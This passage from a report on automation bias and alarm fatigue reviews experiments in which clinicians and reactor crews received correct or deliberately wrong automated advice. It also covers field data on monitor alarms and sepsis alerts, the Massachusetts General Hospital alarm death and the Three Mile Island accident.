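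If 20% of crews misdiagnosed a fault without advice and 50% did so when the software gave the wrong diagnosis, researchers would need about 40 crews in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At eight crews in two years, Halden would take 20 years to test all 80.

Researchers could use fewer crews by giving each one good advice in some scenarios and bad advice in others. But a crew that catches one bad diagnosis will probably check the next more carefully, so its response to the first is the best evidence of how it would behave at work. Combining that response with later ones could make the crews look more vigilant than they are.

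Researchers could study crews faster in plants' own training simulators, which crews already use regularly. The NRC's SACADA database collects results from licensed operators' training scenarios. If several plants added the same scenario with wrong advice to their normal training, and each crew faced it only once, researchers could reach 80 crews without bringing any of them to a laboratory.

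## Experiments with clinicians given imperfect advice

Clinicians are much easier to recruit than reactor crews, and researchers have tested dozens or hundreds of them at a time. Most of these experiments use vignettes, which are short descriptions of patients, sometimes with images. Because the researchers know which advice is wrong, they can count how often wrong advice misleads clinicians and how often good advice corrects their mistakes.

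### Gains and losses from one program

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering, they saw the answer from a program built on a large language model (software trained to generate text), along with the medical sources it cited. They judged whether each source supported the program's answer, and could then change their own.

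Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one did worse. The study's counts allow the effects of good and bad advice to be separated:

| Physician's first answer | Program's answer | Decisions | What changed |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 became right |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | None became right |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 17 became wrong |
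| Right | Right | 473 | 6 became wrong |

Clinicians changed 110 wrong answers to right ones after good advice and 17 right answers to wrong ones after bad advice, a ratio of about 6.5 to 1. They also changed six right answers to wrong ones even though the program's advice matched their original answers. The net gain was 87 right answers out of 736, or 11.8 percentage points.

Physicians who started with the right answer rejected bad advice in 31 of 48 cases, but those who started with the wrong answer also rejected good advice in 61 of 171. The program was right 87.5% of the time, so a physician who always copied it would have done better than the average physician using their own judgement.

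A less accurate program could do more harm than good. Suppose that physicians kept changing their minds at the same rates, and that the program was equally likely to be wrong whether or not the physician's first answer was right. If the program's error rate is *e*, then for every 100 decisions:

- good advice corrects 29.2 × (1 − *e*) × 0.643 answers
- bad advice spoils 70.8 × *e* × 0.354 answers.

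The two are equal when *e* is about 0.43. A program that was wrong more often than that would make physicians less accurate overall. The true break-even point is probably higher, because physicians would likely trust a program less if they noticed it was often wrong.

### Ten seconds per image

Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, tested the effect of a deadline. Twenty-eight pathologists and other trained pathology staff estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then two weeks later with an AI program's estimate shown. The program was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown.

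The table gives the average distance between the participants' estimates and the true percentage, in percentage points.

| | No countdown | Ten-second countdown |
|---|---:|---:|
| Without the program | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| With the program | 11.7 | 12.2 |

The program significantly improved the estimates. It also seemed to offset some of the effect of the countdown, but that could be due to chance.

The result looks worse when the estimates lead to a yes-or-no decision. One kind of DNA test needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so a pathologist has to decide whether a sample meets that threshold. In 560 estimates made with the program, wrong advice turned 38 correct decisions into incorrect ones, while good advice corrected only 29 incorrect decisions.

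Estimates can become more accurate on average while decisions get worse, because people often compromise between their own figure and the program's. If a pathologist correctly estimates that a sample has 20% tumour cells, a program's estimate of 40% may pull theirs up to 30%, which is on the wrong side of the decision threshold. Another pathologist might lower an estimate from 80% to 60% for a sample with 50% tumour cells, which is much more accurate but doesn't change the decision.

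Wrong advice overturned correct decisions equally often with and without the countdown, 19 times in 280 estimates. But when this happened under the countdown, the final estimates missed the truth by 27.8 points on average, compared with 19.4 without it. Across all the images, participants also moved closer to the program's figure under the countdown. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it completely), the average rose from 0.49 to 0.55.

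Some of the 67 changed decisions may have had nothing to do with the program, because people often give a different estimate when they see the same image again. A comparison group that repeated the task without advice would have shown how often this happens. Rosbach and colleagues also point out that real deadlines come from the number of specimens waiting, not from a countdown on each one. In previous research, people under time pressure depended more on automation in one experiment and less in another.

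### Training in AI and experience of the job

A course on how AI goes wrong is a larger intervention than a written warning. In 2025, Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that the physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into the advice for three of the six vignettes.

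| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---:|---:|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% |

These averages include the cases without inserted errors. If both groups did equally well on those, the share of correct leading diagnoses in the other three fell from about 90% to about 62%.

The physicians had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, so lack of time is an unlikely explanation. They were free to ignore the advice, but about 70% consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The researchers intended the errors to be subtle but identifiable by trained doctors, according to Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a copy of the trial's registration.

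Bad advice still misled these physicians after training, but the training may have helped, because untrained physicians might have done much worse. To measure the benefit, researchers would need to give the same flawed advice to physicians who had not taken the course. They would also need a group given no advice to find out whether flawed advice is worse than none.

Years of practice seem to offer some protection. In the mammography experiment described earlier, by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build up trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

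| Experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---:|---:|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were correct. A trial without wrong suggestions would therefore have missed the main advantage of experience, as well as the large drop in accuracy in every group.

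Other studies suggest the same. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, doctors and medical students diagnosed ear infections with advice from an invented AI. On a measure where values above 1 mean the advice misled people, students scored 1.4 and doctors with at least 11 years of experience scored 0.9. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the tumour-cell experiment and found that more experienced participants relied less on the program.

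### Explanations

In a 2023 *JAMA* study, Jabbour and colleagues tested whether clinicians who could see why a program gave its advice would notice when the reasoning was bad. Hospital clinicians read nine vignettes of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to *The Hospitalist*, 226 of them saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions alone.

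Clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points when they saw ordinary predictions with explanations, but fell by 11.3 points when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023). Explanations did not prevent this drop, even though they highlighted that the biased model was using irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

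Explanations have not added much to accurate advice either. One common type highlights the parts of an image that most influenced the program. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with AI predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and highlighting, but the last increase was not statistically significant. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, AI advice raised clinicians' accuracy from 66.2% to 72.3%, and adding explanations did not raise it significantly further.

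Language models can explain themselves in ordinary sentences, which might be easier to check than a highlighted image. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each. Some worked alone and the others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats:

| Format | Accuracy of the advice | Change in radiologists' accuracy | How often they followed wrong advice |
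|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses with brief reasons | 65% for the top diagnosis | +2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| A diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors. The last column only partly supports this. Radiologists who saw the reasoning rejected wrong advice far more often than those who saw a ranked list, but about as often as those who saw hardly any explanation. The figure for reasoning also comes from only four cases, because the advice in that format was right in the other 16.

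Part of the benefit came from better advice, because GPT-4 was more accurate when it had to reason step by step. In cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage. However, that comparison left out the cases in which the format was most likely to matter, and an analysis of all the cases that adjusted for the accuracy of the advice still favoured step-by-step reasoning. The evidence against the ranked list is clearer, because radiologists tended to follow its first entry even when that entry was wrong.

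Citations may be even more persuasive than reasoning. In the dermatology experiment, Chanda and colleagues compared physicians who thought at least one source supported the program's answer with those who thought none did.

| | A source seemed to support the advice | No source seemed to support it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Adopted good advice after a wrong first answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
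| Resisted bad advice after a right first answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The researchers did not control which sources seemed supportive, so the direction of causation is uncertain. A physician who already found the program's answer convincing may have read its sources more generously, despite instructions to judge them separately. Even so, the physicians had examined the sources, and they abandoned the right answer in 15 of the 23 cases in which a source seemed to support bad advice. This is a problem for the FDA's fourth condition for advisory software, because clinicians may check the basis of a recommendation and become more convinced of a mistake.

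### Accuracy ratings and warnings

A warning about a particular piece of advice might work better than general training because it comes when the clinician needs it. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians with AI training six vignettes with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had inserted serious errors into three pieces of advice.

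Half the physicians saw only the advice. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. Their reasoning scores were 7.6 percentage points higher, although the true difference could plausibly be from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

The trial tested the two kinds of information together, so either could have produced the improvement. The case-by-case rating seems the more likely cause, because it shows physicians which advice to check.

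The ratings came from three other language models, which may have found the inserted errors easier to recognise than the mistakes a model makes by itself. If several models learned the same misconception from similar data, all three could approve a wrong answer, and the light would be green. Physicians who had learned to rely on the light might then check the answer less carefully than they would without it. A trial using errors that ChatGPT made by itself would show how often this happens.

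General warnings have had some success outside clinical practice. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, participants classified tissue samples for invented diseases with help from a biased AI, and warnings reduced how much they adopted its bias. Because the diseases were invented, participants could not use medical knowledge to spot the errors. Warnings might help clinicians more, because they have that knowledge, or less, because they already feel able to judge.

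Clinicians' confidence is a poor guide to whether an aid's advice is wrong. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when an AI aid suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it suggested the wrong one, but their confidence did not follow the aid's accuracy. In the tumour-cell experiment, people who felt more confident while using the program tended to rely on it more. Clinicians who checked the advice only when they felt unsure would therefore miss many of the cases that need checking.

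### Improving on a poor recommendation

In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when clinicians can adjust advice rather than only accept or reject it as a whole. The researchers first tested an AI model on the records of 6,928 patients with probable sepsis. Overall, its recommendations appeared better than the treatment the patients' clinicians had chosen, but this advantage disappeared in some kinds of complicated case, such as patients with abnormal results in several organ systems. Physicians most wanted help with these cases, and a disclosure of only the overall result would have hidden the model's weakness in them.

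The researchers then gave 228 US critical care physicians four to six complicated cases each. For each case, the physician chose among 14 to 16 combinations of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. Five sepsis experts, who did not see the AI's advice, had already rated every option. Each physician had one case without advice for comparison. The median time per case was 106 seconds.

| Advice | Best-rated treatment chosen | If physicians had always followed the advice |
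|---|---:|---:|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did much better than they would have by following it. Their advantage over unaided physicians was not statistically significant, but they did significantly better than physicians who saw options to avoid.

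The clinicians chose the exact treatment the AI recommended 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% when they worked alone, and this increase was not significantly smaller when the advice was poor. However, when the advice was poor, many chose a neighbouring treatment, for example by accepting the recommended fluids but changing the drugs. These neighbouring treatments were much more likely to be among the best than treatments further from the recommendation.

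Less prescriptive advice seems to have discouraged independent thinking, contrary to the researchers' expectations. Some physicians found several conflicting options confusing, and 23 who were shown which options to avoid said they would rather know what to do. When the AI wrongly advised against good treatments, physicians chose them less often. A simple recommendation may have left physicians more time to think about the patient, though only a few said it had made them reconsider the case.

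A study that counted only whether physicians followed the advice would have missed these adjustments. It would have recorded a physician who kept the good part of a poor plan as rejecting the whole plan.

### What clinicians believe and what they do

Few experiments measure both what clinicians understand about a program's limits and how the same clinicians respond when it is wrong. The trials of AI-trained physicians come close, but a course certificate doesn't show whether a physician can name the weakness that matters in a particular case.

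In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) recorded both the actions and the beliefs of 105 physicians, who decided whether to give each of 60 fictitious patients an unproven drug. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive, but the labels were meaningless, since 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated ones recovered in both groups. The physicians knew nothing about how the AI worked, but they learned immediately whether each patient had recovered.

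Participants gave the drug to 89% of the patients with the "high" label and 56% of those with the "low" label. Afterwards, they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, though the correct answer was 50 for both.

The physicians' own choices made the labels look accurate. At those treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 patients labelled "high" would recover, compared with about 14 of the 30 labelled "low". The difference arises entirely because fewer of the patients labelled "low" received the drug. To discover this, a physician would have had to compare treated patients across the two groups. In a second experiment, the physicians failed to notice that the drug did not work for anyone.

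Physicians also rated the reliability of the AI's labels at the end, but their ratings did not predict how much the labels had affected their treatment decisions. A regulator who asked physicians only how reliable they thought the system was would have learned little about which of them were following it.

*Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small experiment mostly with nurses, found a similar gap. Participants trusted wrong recommendations less than correct ones on average, but still accepted half of the wrong ones. They may have doubted the advice but accepted it because it was plausible or hard to check. The same article describes a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues in which 223 dermatologists relied little on AI advice, and even less when it was wrong. Specialists looking at images in their own field are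 probably better able to recognize a wrong suggestion than nurses reading a short description.

Recording what each clinician knows beforehand would help, as suggested earlier for reactor crews. If clinicians who could explain a limit made as many errors as those who could not, passing a comprehension test would be poor evidence of safety.

### What vignettes leave out

A wrong answer to a vignette harms nobody, and Rosbach and colleagues suggest that their unpaid volunteers may have been less careful than they are at work. Physicians who would have to explain a missed diagnosis to a family might check the advice more thoroughly, but fear of blame could also make them reluctant to overrule a program.

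Vignettes also leave out information that could expose an error in the advice. A physician at the bedside can examine the patient, order another test or come back in an hour. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, radiographers and students looked at X-rays on their own devices, one image at a time, although at work they would have compared all the images on a proper screen. Limits like these may make clinicians look more dependent on advice than they are.

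Other omissions probably have the opposite effect. Participants can usually finish one case before starting the next, while a nurse on a ward may have to leave a patient halfway through checking an alert. The experiments also leave out colleagues, who might notice a mistake or might repeat the program's diagnosis until it seems established. One physician in the sepsis experiment felt as if "someone else was watching over me" when using the AI, which suggests that advice on a screen can have some of the effect of a colleague.

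Simulated consultations include some of the clinical work that written cases leave out, such as talking to a patient and deciding what to ask. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 105 of 140 consultations (75%) with live AI assistance and 78 of 120 (65%) without it. AI advice therefore has an overall benefit in simulated consultations as well as in written cases.

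Repeated exposure is the hardest condition to reproduce in an experiment. Clinicians may use the same program for years, and their trust can change with each success or failure. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found cases in which trust fell sharply after people saw a program make mistakes, even though it was performing as well as expected. A session with six vignettes, three with errors, may make participants more suspicious than they would be after months of good advice.

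Programs used in practice may be wrong much less often. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which the program was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, or 2.3%. By a strict definition, pathologists adopted its error and lost accuracy in 12 of those 120 readings. That is one in ten of the readings with wrong advice, but only about one in 440 of all readings.

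At that rate, a pathologist would have to read nearly 900 cases to encounter 20 errors. Better programs will make such errors rarer. That is good for patients, but it gives clinicians less practice in catching errors, as Bainbridge predicted for operators of automated plants.

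## Field records, surveys and accident investigations

Researchers running an experiment know which advice is wrong because they planned the errors. In real work, someone has to work out afterwards whether an alarm was right, often from incomplete records. But field evidence covers what experiments leave out, such as months of routine alarms and patients who could be harmed.

### Thousands of alarms per patient

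A pulse oximeter shines light through a finger or a baby's foot to estimate oxygen saturation, the share of haemoglobin in the blood that carries oxygen. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026) reports 565,413 oximeter alarms in a Kenyan newborn unit. The median was 9,993 alarms per baby, and the highest count in one hour was 201, about one every 18 seconds.

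Of these alarms, 87% lasted 30 seconds or less. If the monitors had waited 30 seconds before sounding, they would have produced only about 72,000 alarms. But staff would then have learned of every lasting fall in oxygen 30 seconds later, which could matter for a baby who was deteriorating quickly.

About 2% of the audible alarms, or roughly 5,200, lasted more than ten minutes. The log alone cannot show whether staff ignored these alarms or were already at the bedside, treating a baby whose oxygen was slow to recover.

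The share of alarms that are real also depends on the definition. Under a 2020 amendment to the international alarm standard, an alarm is actionable if staff should intervene within a certain time to prevent or counteract deterioration. By that definition, fewer than 23% of intensive care alarms are actionable, according to *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets*. The review *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* reports that 72% to 99% of alarms were non-actionable in earlier studies. Yet *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites research in which 70.8% of alarms were valid and only 15.3% were false.

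These figures are compatible because an alarm can be valid without being actionable. If a baby's oxygen falls below the limit for eight seconds and recovers by itself, the monitor has measured correctly, but the nurse doesn't need to do anything. A manufacturer could therefore say that most of its alarms are accurate while nurses say that most are useless. A comprehension question about how often an alarm is right needs to specify whether "right" means valid or actionable.

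### How quickly nurses respond

Video can show what staff did after an alarm. Bonafide and colleagues (2015), in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time in a Children's Hospital*, recorded 210 hours of video of 36 nurses. They found that 87% of alarms in intensive care and 99% on an ordinary ward were non-actionable. The more non-actionable alarms a nurse had been exposed to in the previous two hours, the longer they took to respond to the next alarm.

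This resembles the laboratory finding that people match their responses to an alarm's reliability, but workload could also explain it. A child who sets off many alarms probably needs more care, so the nurse may respond slowly because they are busy providing that care.

In *Video Analysis of Factors Associated With Response Time to Physiologic Monitor Alarms in a Children's Hospital* (2017), Bonafide's team recorded 11,745 alarms from 100 children on a ward. Only 50 were actionable. After statistical adjustment, the median response time was 10.4 minutes, but it varied greatly with the circumstances:

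| Circumstance | Median response (minutes) | Median response otherwise (minutes) |
|---|---:|---:|
| The alarm signalled a lethal heart rhythm | 1.2 | 10.4 |
| The nurse had only one patient | 3.5 | 10.6 |
| The nurse had less than a year's experience | 4.4 | 8.8 |
| The child had earlier alarms that needed action | 5.5 | 10.7 |
| No family member was at the bedside | 6.3 | 11.7 |

Most of these differences look like good judgement. Nurses responded fastest to the most dangerous alarms, and more slowly when a parent was there to call for help. Experienced nurses also responded more slowly, perhaps because they had learned which alarms can wait, or perhaps because they had become less vigilant. Response times rose by about 15% with each hour of a shift. Judgement probably doesn't explain that increase, since there is no obvious reason why alarms would matter less later in a shift.

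The study cannot show how much harm the delays caused, because so few alarms required action. The nurses also knew about the cameras, so they may have responded faster than usual.

Teaching seems to help somewhat. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, observers classed a response as effective if a nurse checked the alarm, interpreted it, and dealt with the cause or informed a doctor. The share of effective responses rose from 38.9% before nurses received a manual on alarms to 46.9% afterwards. The remaining responses, classed as ineffective, included silencing, delaying and ignoring alarms. Some of these may have been sensible, since a nurse who could see from across the room that a sensor had fallen off might have good reason to delay.

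Making alarms easier to check may achieve more. *Faster clinical response to the onset of adverse events* describes an experiment in which nurses used a smartwatch that helped them sort alarms. Their median response time to actionable alarms was 3.3 minutes with the watch and 8.1 minutes without it. The researchers attribute the difference to the reduced effort of checking each alarm. The watch did not teach nurses about the monitors' limits, so ignorance of those limits probably does not fully explain the slower responses without it.

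### What staff do after a sepsis alert

A sepsis model evaluated on real hospital stays was about as reliable as the invented alert in the earlier example, which was right 16% of the time. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) examined 31,951 hospital stays, 1,049 of which involved sepsis. At the chosen threshold, the model's positive predictive value was 14.5%, or about six false alerts for every true one.

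The model's sensitivity was 62%, so it missed about 399 of the 1,049 cases, but its negative predictive value was 98.5%, mainly because sepsis was rare. A patient's chance of sepsis was 3.3% before the model gave any result and still about 1.5% when there was no alert. A nurse who heard that the absence of an alert was "98.5% accurate" could easily find it too reassuring.

Performance also differs between hospitals. In an earlier test on 38,455 hospital stays, a widely used sepsis model from Epic, a supplier of electronic health records, detected only 33% of cases. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) found that the updated version was better on every measure. It would score a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without it 82% to 92% of the time, depending on the hospital. Experience with the model at one hospital may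 therefore mislead staff who move to another.

*Evaluation of Sepsis Algorithmic Alerts Among Hospitalized Pediatric Patients in Qatar* (2026) reviewed clinical actions in the first 24 hours after an alert. Of roughly 1,900 children, 659 had an alert at admission. Doctors upgraded antibiotics for 60 of these children (9.1%), and 102 of them (15.5%) had at least one positive culture, in which a laboratory grew microbes from a sample such as blood or urine.

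Across the whole study, staff managed 107 children as having sepsis on the basis of both an alert and their own suspicion. Even if all 107 had an alert at admission, they would be only about one in six of the children with admission alerts. Staff also treated 18 children for sepsis with neither an alert nor a recorded suspicion.

A low response rate is appropriate if most alerts are false, and some children may already have been on the right antibiotics. The records do not show whether a doctor examined a child and rejected the alert or never read it. The doctors' judgement also determined which of the 114 confirmed cases counted as true sepsis. If a doctor wrongly dismissed an alert and nobody later corrected the diagnosis, the study would count the alert as false and the dismissal as correct.

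Responding promptly to an alert may improve survival. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* summarises a study of TREWS, a sepsis alert used in five US hospitals. Among the study's 6,877 patients with sepsis, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians confirmed the alert within three hours, after adjustment for other differences. But the study did not randomly assign clinicians to respond quickly or slowly. They may have confirmed the alert sooner on quieter shifts, when they also had more time for the patient's other care.

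If a doctor recognises sepsis and starts treatment before the alert appears, there may be nothing left to do afterwards, so the log would show no response to the alert even though the patient received good care. Hospitals also differ in who receives alerts and what should happen next, and the literature covers these questions inconsistently, according to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic Clinical Data* (2026). Hospitals could learn more by recording when each person opened the alert, what they already suspected and any reason for dismissing it. A one-click list of reasons would be quick to use, but busy staff might choose the first one.

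### What clinicians know about pulse oximeters

Surveys can measure operators' knowledge more directly than logs can, and the pulse oximeter is a good device to ask about because clinicians use it constantly. Its well-known limits include distorted readings caused by movement or poor circulation. In carbon monoxide poisoning, it also counts haemoglobin carrying carbon monoxide as though it carried oxygen, so a dangerously ill patient can have a normal reading.

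*Knowledge about pulse oximetry among medical and nursing staff* (Stoneham, Saville and Wilson, 1994) reports a survey of 30 junior doctors and 30 nurses. Of these, 97% did not understand how a pulse oximeter worked, and many were confused about what could affect its readings. The confusion about readings is more worrying, because a nurse does not need to know how haemoglobin absorbs light but does need to know that cold hands can produce a misleading number. The survey is old and small, so it is weak evidence about clinicians today.

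Skin pigmentation has since become the most discussed limit. The review *The accuracy of pulse oximetry in measuring oxygen saturation* (2022) concluded that oximeters may overestimate saturation in people with dark skin. The average error was small, but it could affect decisions for patients close to a treatment threshold. *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (Sjoding et al., 2020) examined readings of 92% to 96%, which would usually cause little concern. Blood tests showed a true saturation below 88% for 11.7% of these readings in Black patients and 3.6% in White patients.

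*Performance of pulse oximeters as a function of race* analysed one hospital's records and found no clinically significant difference in accuracy by skin pigmentation. The researchers graded skin colour directly instead of using race as a substitute, which is an advantage. But 90% of their measurements came from patients with lighter skin, and they used only one type of oximeter, an advanced one. Their result may mean that some devices perform better than others rather than that clinicians can ignore the problem.

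There is less evidence on how many clinicians know about this limit than on the limit itself. To find out, researchers could describe a breathless patient with dark skin and a reading of 93%, and ask clinicians what they would do. A good answer would be to assess the patient and consider a blood test. Subtracting a fixed correction would be a mistake, because the error varies between patients and devices.

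Surveys often ask for opinions or confidence, which are easier to collect than test scores. *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* (2026) reports that many trainees found sepsis alerts disruptive and unhelpful, but a trainee can dislike an alert and still understand it well. Confidence is also a poor substitute for a test score. *Accuracy of Physician Self-assessment Compared With Observed Measures of Competence* (Davis et al., 2006) reviewed 20 comparisons between doctors' self-ratings and external assessments, and 13 showed little, no or an inverse relationship.

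To link knowledge to behaviour, researchers have to test what people know and then watch the same people at work. Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues (2017), in *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*, came close by combining a questionnaire with video of nurses in a newborn intensive care unit. Their questionnaire, however, used rating scales, which suit opinions better than knowledge. The alarm manual study observed behaviour before and after teaching, but other changes on the unit during that time could have contributed to the improvement.

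Treatment records show that the oximeter's error can affect care. In *Racial and Ethnic Discrepancy in Pulse Oximetry and Delayed Identification of Treatment Eligibility Among Patients With COVID-19*, Fawzy and colleagues (2022) identified 1,903 patients whose readings had probably made them appear ineligible for treatment. Clinicians never recognised that 451 of them were eligible, and more than half of those 451 were Black. Some of the clinicians may have known about the limit but followed a treatment rule based on the displayed number. If so, a lower threshold for ordering blood tests would probably help more than further training.

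### A death at Massachusetts General Hospital

In January 2010, an 89-year-old heart patient died at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston. Someone had turned off the crisis alarm, the loudest on the patient's monitor. Kowalczyk (2010) reported in *The Boston Globe* that the patient's heart rate fell for about 20 minutes before it stopped. Meanwhile, the system beeped more quietly at the nurses' station and displayed messages on hallway signs. The ten nurses on duty told investigators that they did not remember hearing the beeps or seeing the messages.

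Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue, the tendency to stop noticing alarms after hearing too many, had contributed to the death. This is plausible, particularly because ten people missed the same signals. But the investigators could not tell from the interviews whether a nurse had never heard the beeps or had heard them, assumed they were unimportant and forgotten them.

The alarm's off switch was a more definite problem. A nurse who took silence to mean that the patient was stable would have been wrong for the same reason as the operators at Salem. The hospital removed this hazard by disabling the off switch on its monitors, which it could do without establishing what each nurse had heard.

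Investigators also know the outcome, which can make the earlier decisions look worse. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) tested this in *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*. They gave 112 anaesthetists case descriptions in two versions that differed only in whether the patient's injury was temporary or permanent. The share who judged the care appropriate was about 30 percentage points lower when the injury was permanent. A panel investigating an ignored alarm could reduce this bias by first asking some reviewers to judge the response without telling them what happened to the patient.

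Counts of alarm-related deaths also need interpretation. *Translation and psychometric evaluation of the Chinese version*, an article on an alarm fatigue questionnaire, cites 566 alarm-related deaths in US databases and attributes them to fatigue. Such reports can also involve disconnected wires, wrong settings or broken equipment, so fatigue may not explain them all. Hospitals also may not report every death in which an alarm played a part.

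### Three Mile Island

The accident at Three Mile Island Unit 2 began at about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, when the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. Pressure in the reactor system rose, a relief valve opened to release it, and the reactor shut down automatically. The valve should have closed within seconds, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours.

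A light on the control panel showed only the command sent to a valve, not the valve's position. When the system cut the power that held the valve open, the light went out, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. The plant had installed the light after a problem with the same valve a year earlier, according to the Kemeny Commission, which President Carter appointed to investigate the accident.

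Other instruments could have revealed the leak, but each had a familiar and less serious explanation:

| Indication | What the operators concluded | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| The relief valve's light was off | The valve had closed | The valve had received the command to close but was stuck open |
| The pipe beyond the valve was hot | Valves were leaking slightly, as they had before the accident | Hot water and steam were pouring through the open valve |
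| The water level in the pressuriser was high | The reactor system had too much water | Steam was forming elsewhere and pushing water into the pressuriser |

One of the plant's procedures listed a high temperature in that pipe as a sign of an open valve. But valves had been leaking before the accident, so the operators were used to high readings. They had learned to discount the evidence they now needed, much as nurses learn to respond slowly after repeated false alarms.

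The pressuriser was even more misleading. It normally holds a cushion of steam above the water, and the operators had learned never to let it fill completely with water, because they would then lose control of the pressure. When the level rose, they sharply reduced the flow of emergency cooling water, which had started automatically. This would have been reasonable if the system had been too full, but with the valve open, it left the top of the reactor core uncovered, and about half the core melted.

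The flood of alarms described earlier made the diagnosis harder. The alarm printer fell more than two and a half hours behind, so the operators could not use it to work out the order of events. One of them told the commission, "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel." A supervisor who had just arrived suspected the relief valve, and the crew closed the block valve behind it at 6.22 a.m. This fits Bye's suggestion that people outside the immediate work may have a better overview, though one case is not much evidence.

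The operators' qualifications did not predict what happened. The commission found that the plant's training met the NRC's standards and that its candidates had scored above the national average in licensing examinations. But candidates could do badly on the emergency section and still pass overall. The simulator the operators trained on also could not reproduce the combination they faced in the accident, a rising pressuriser level with falling pressure.

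That combination had already occurred in September 1977 at Davis-Besse, a similar plant in Ohio, where a relief valve stuck open and the operators also cut back the emergency cooling water. They recognised the problem in about 20 minutes, and the reactor had been running at low power, so the core was not damaged. Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox, which designed both reactors, called for clearer instructions to operators, but Three Mile Island had not received them by the time of its accident.

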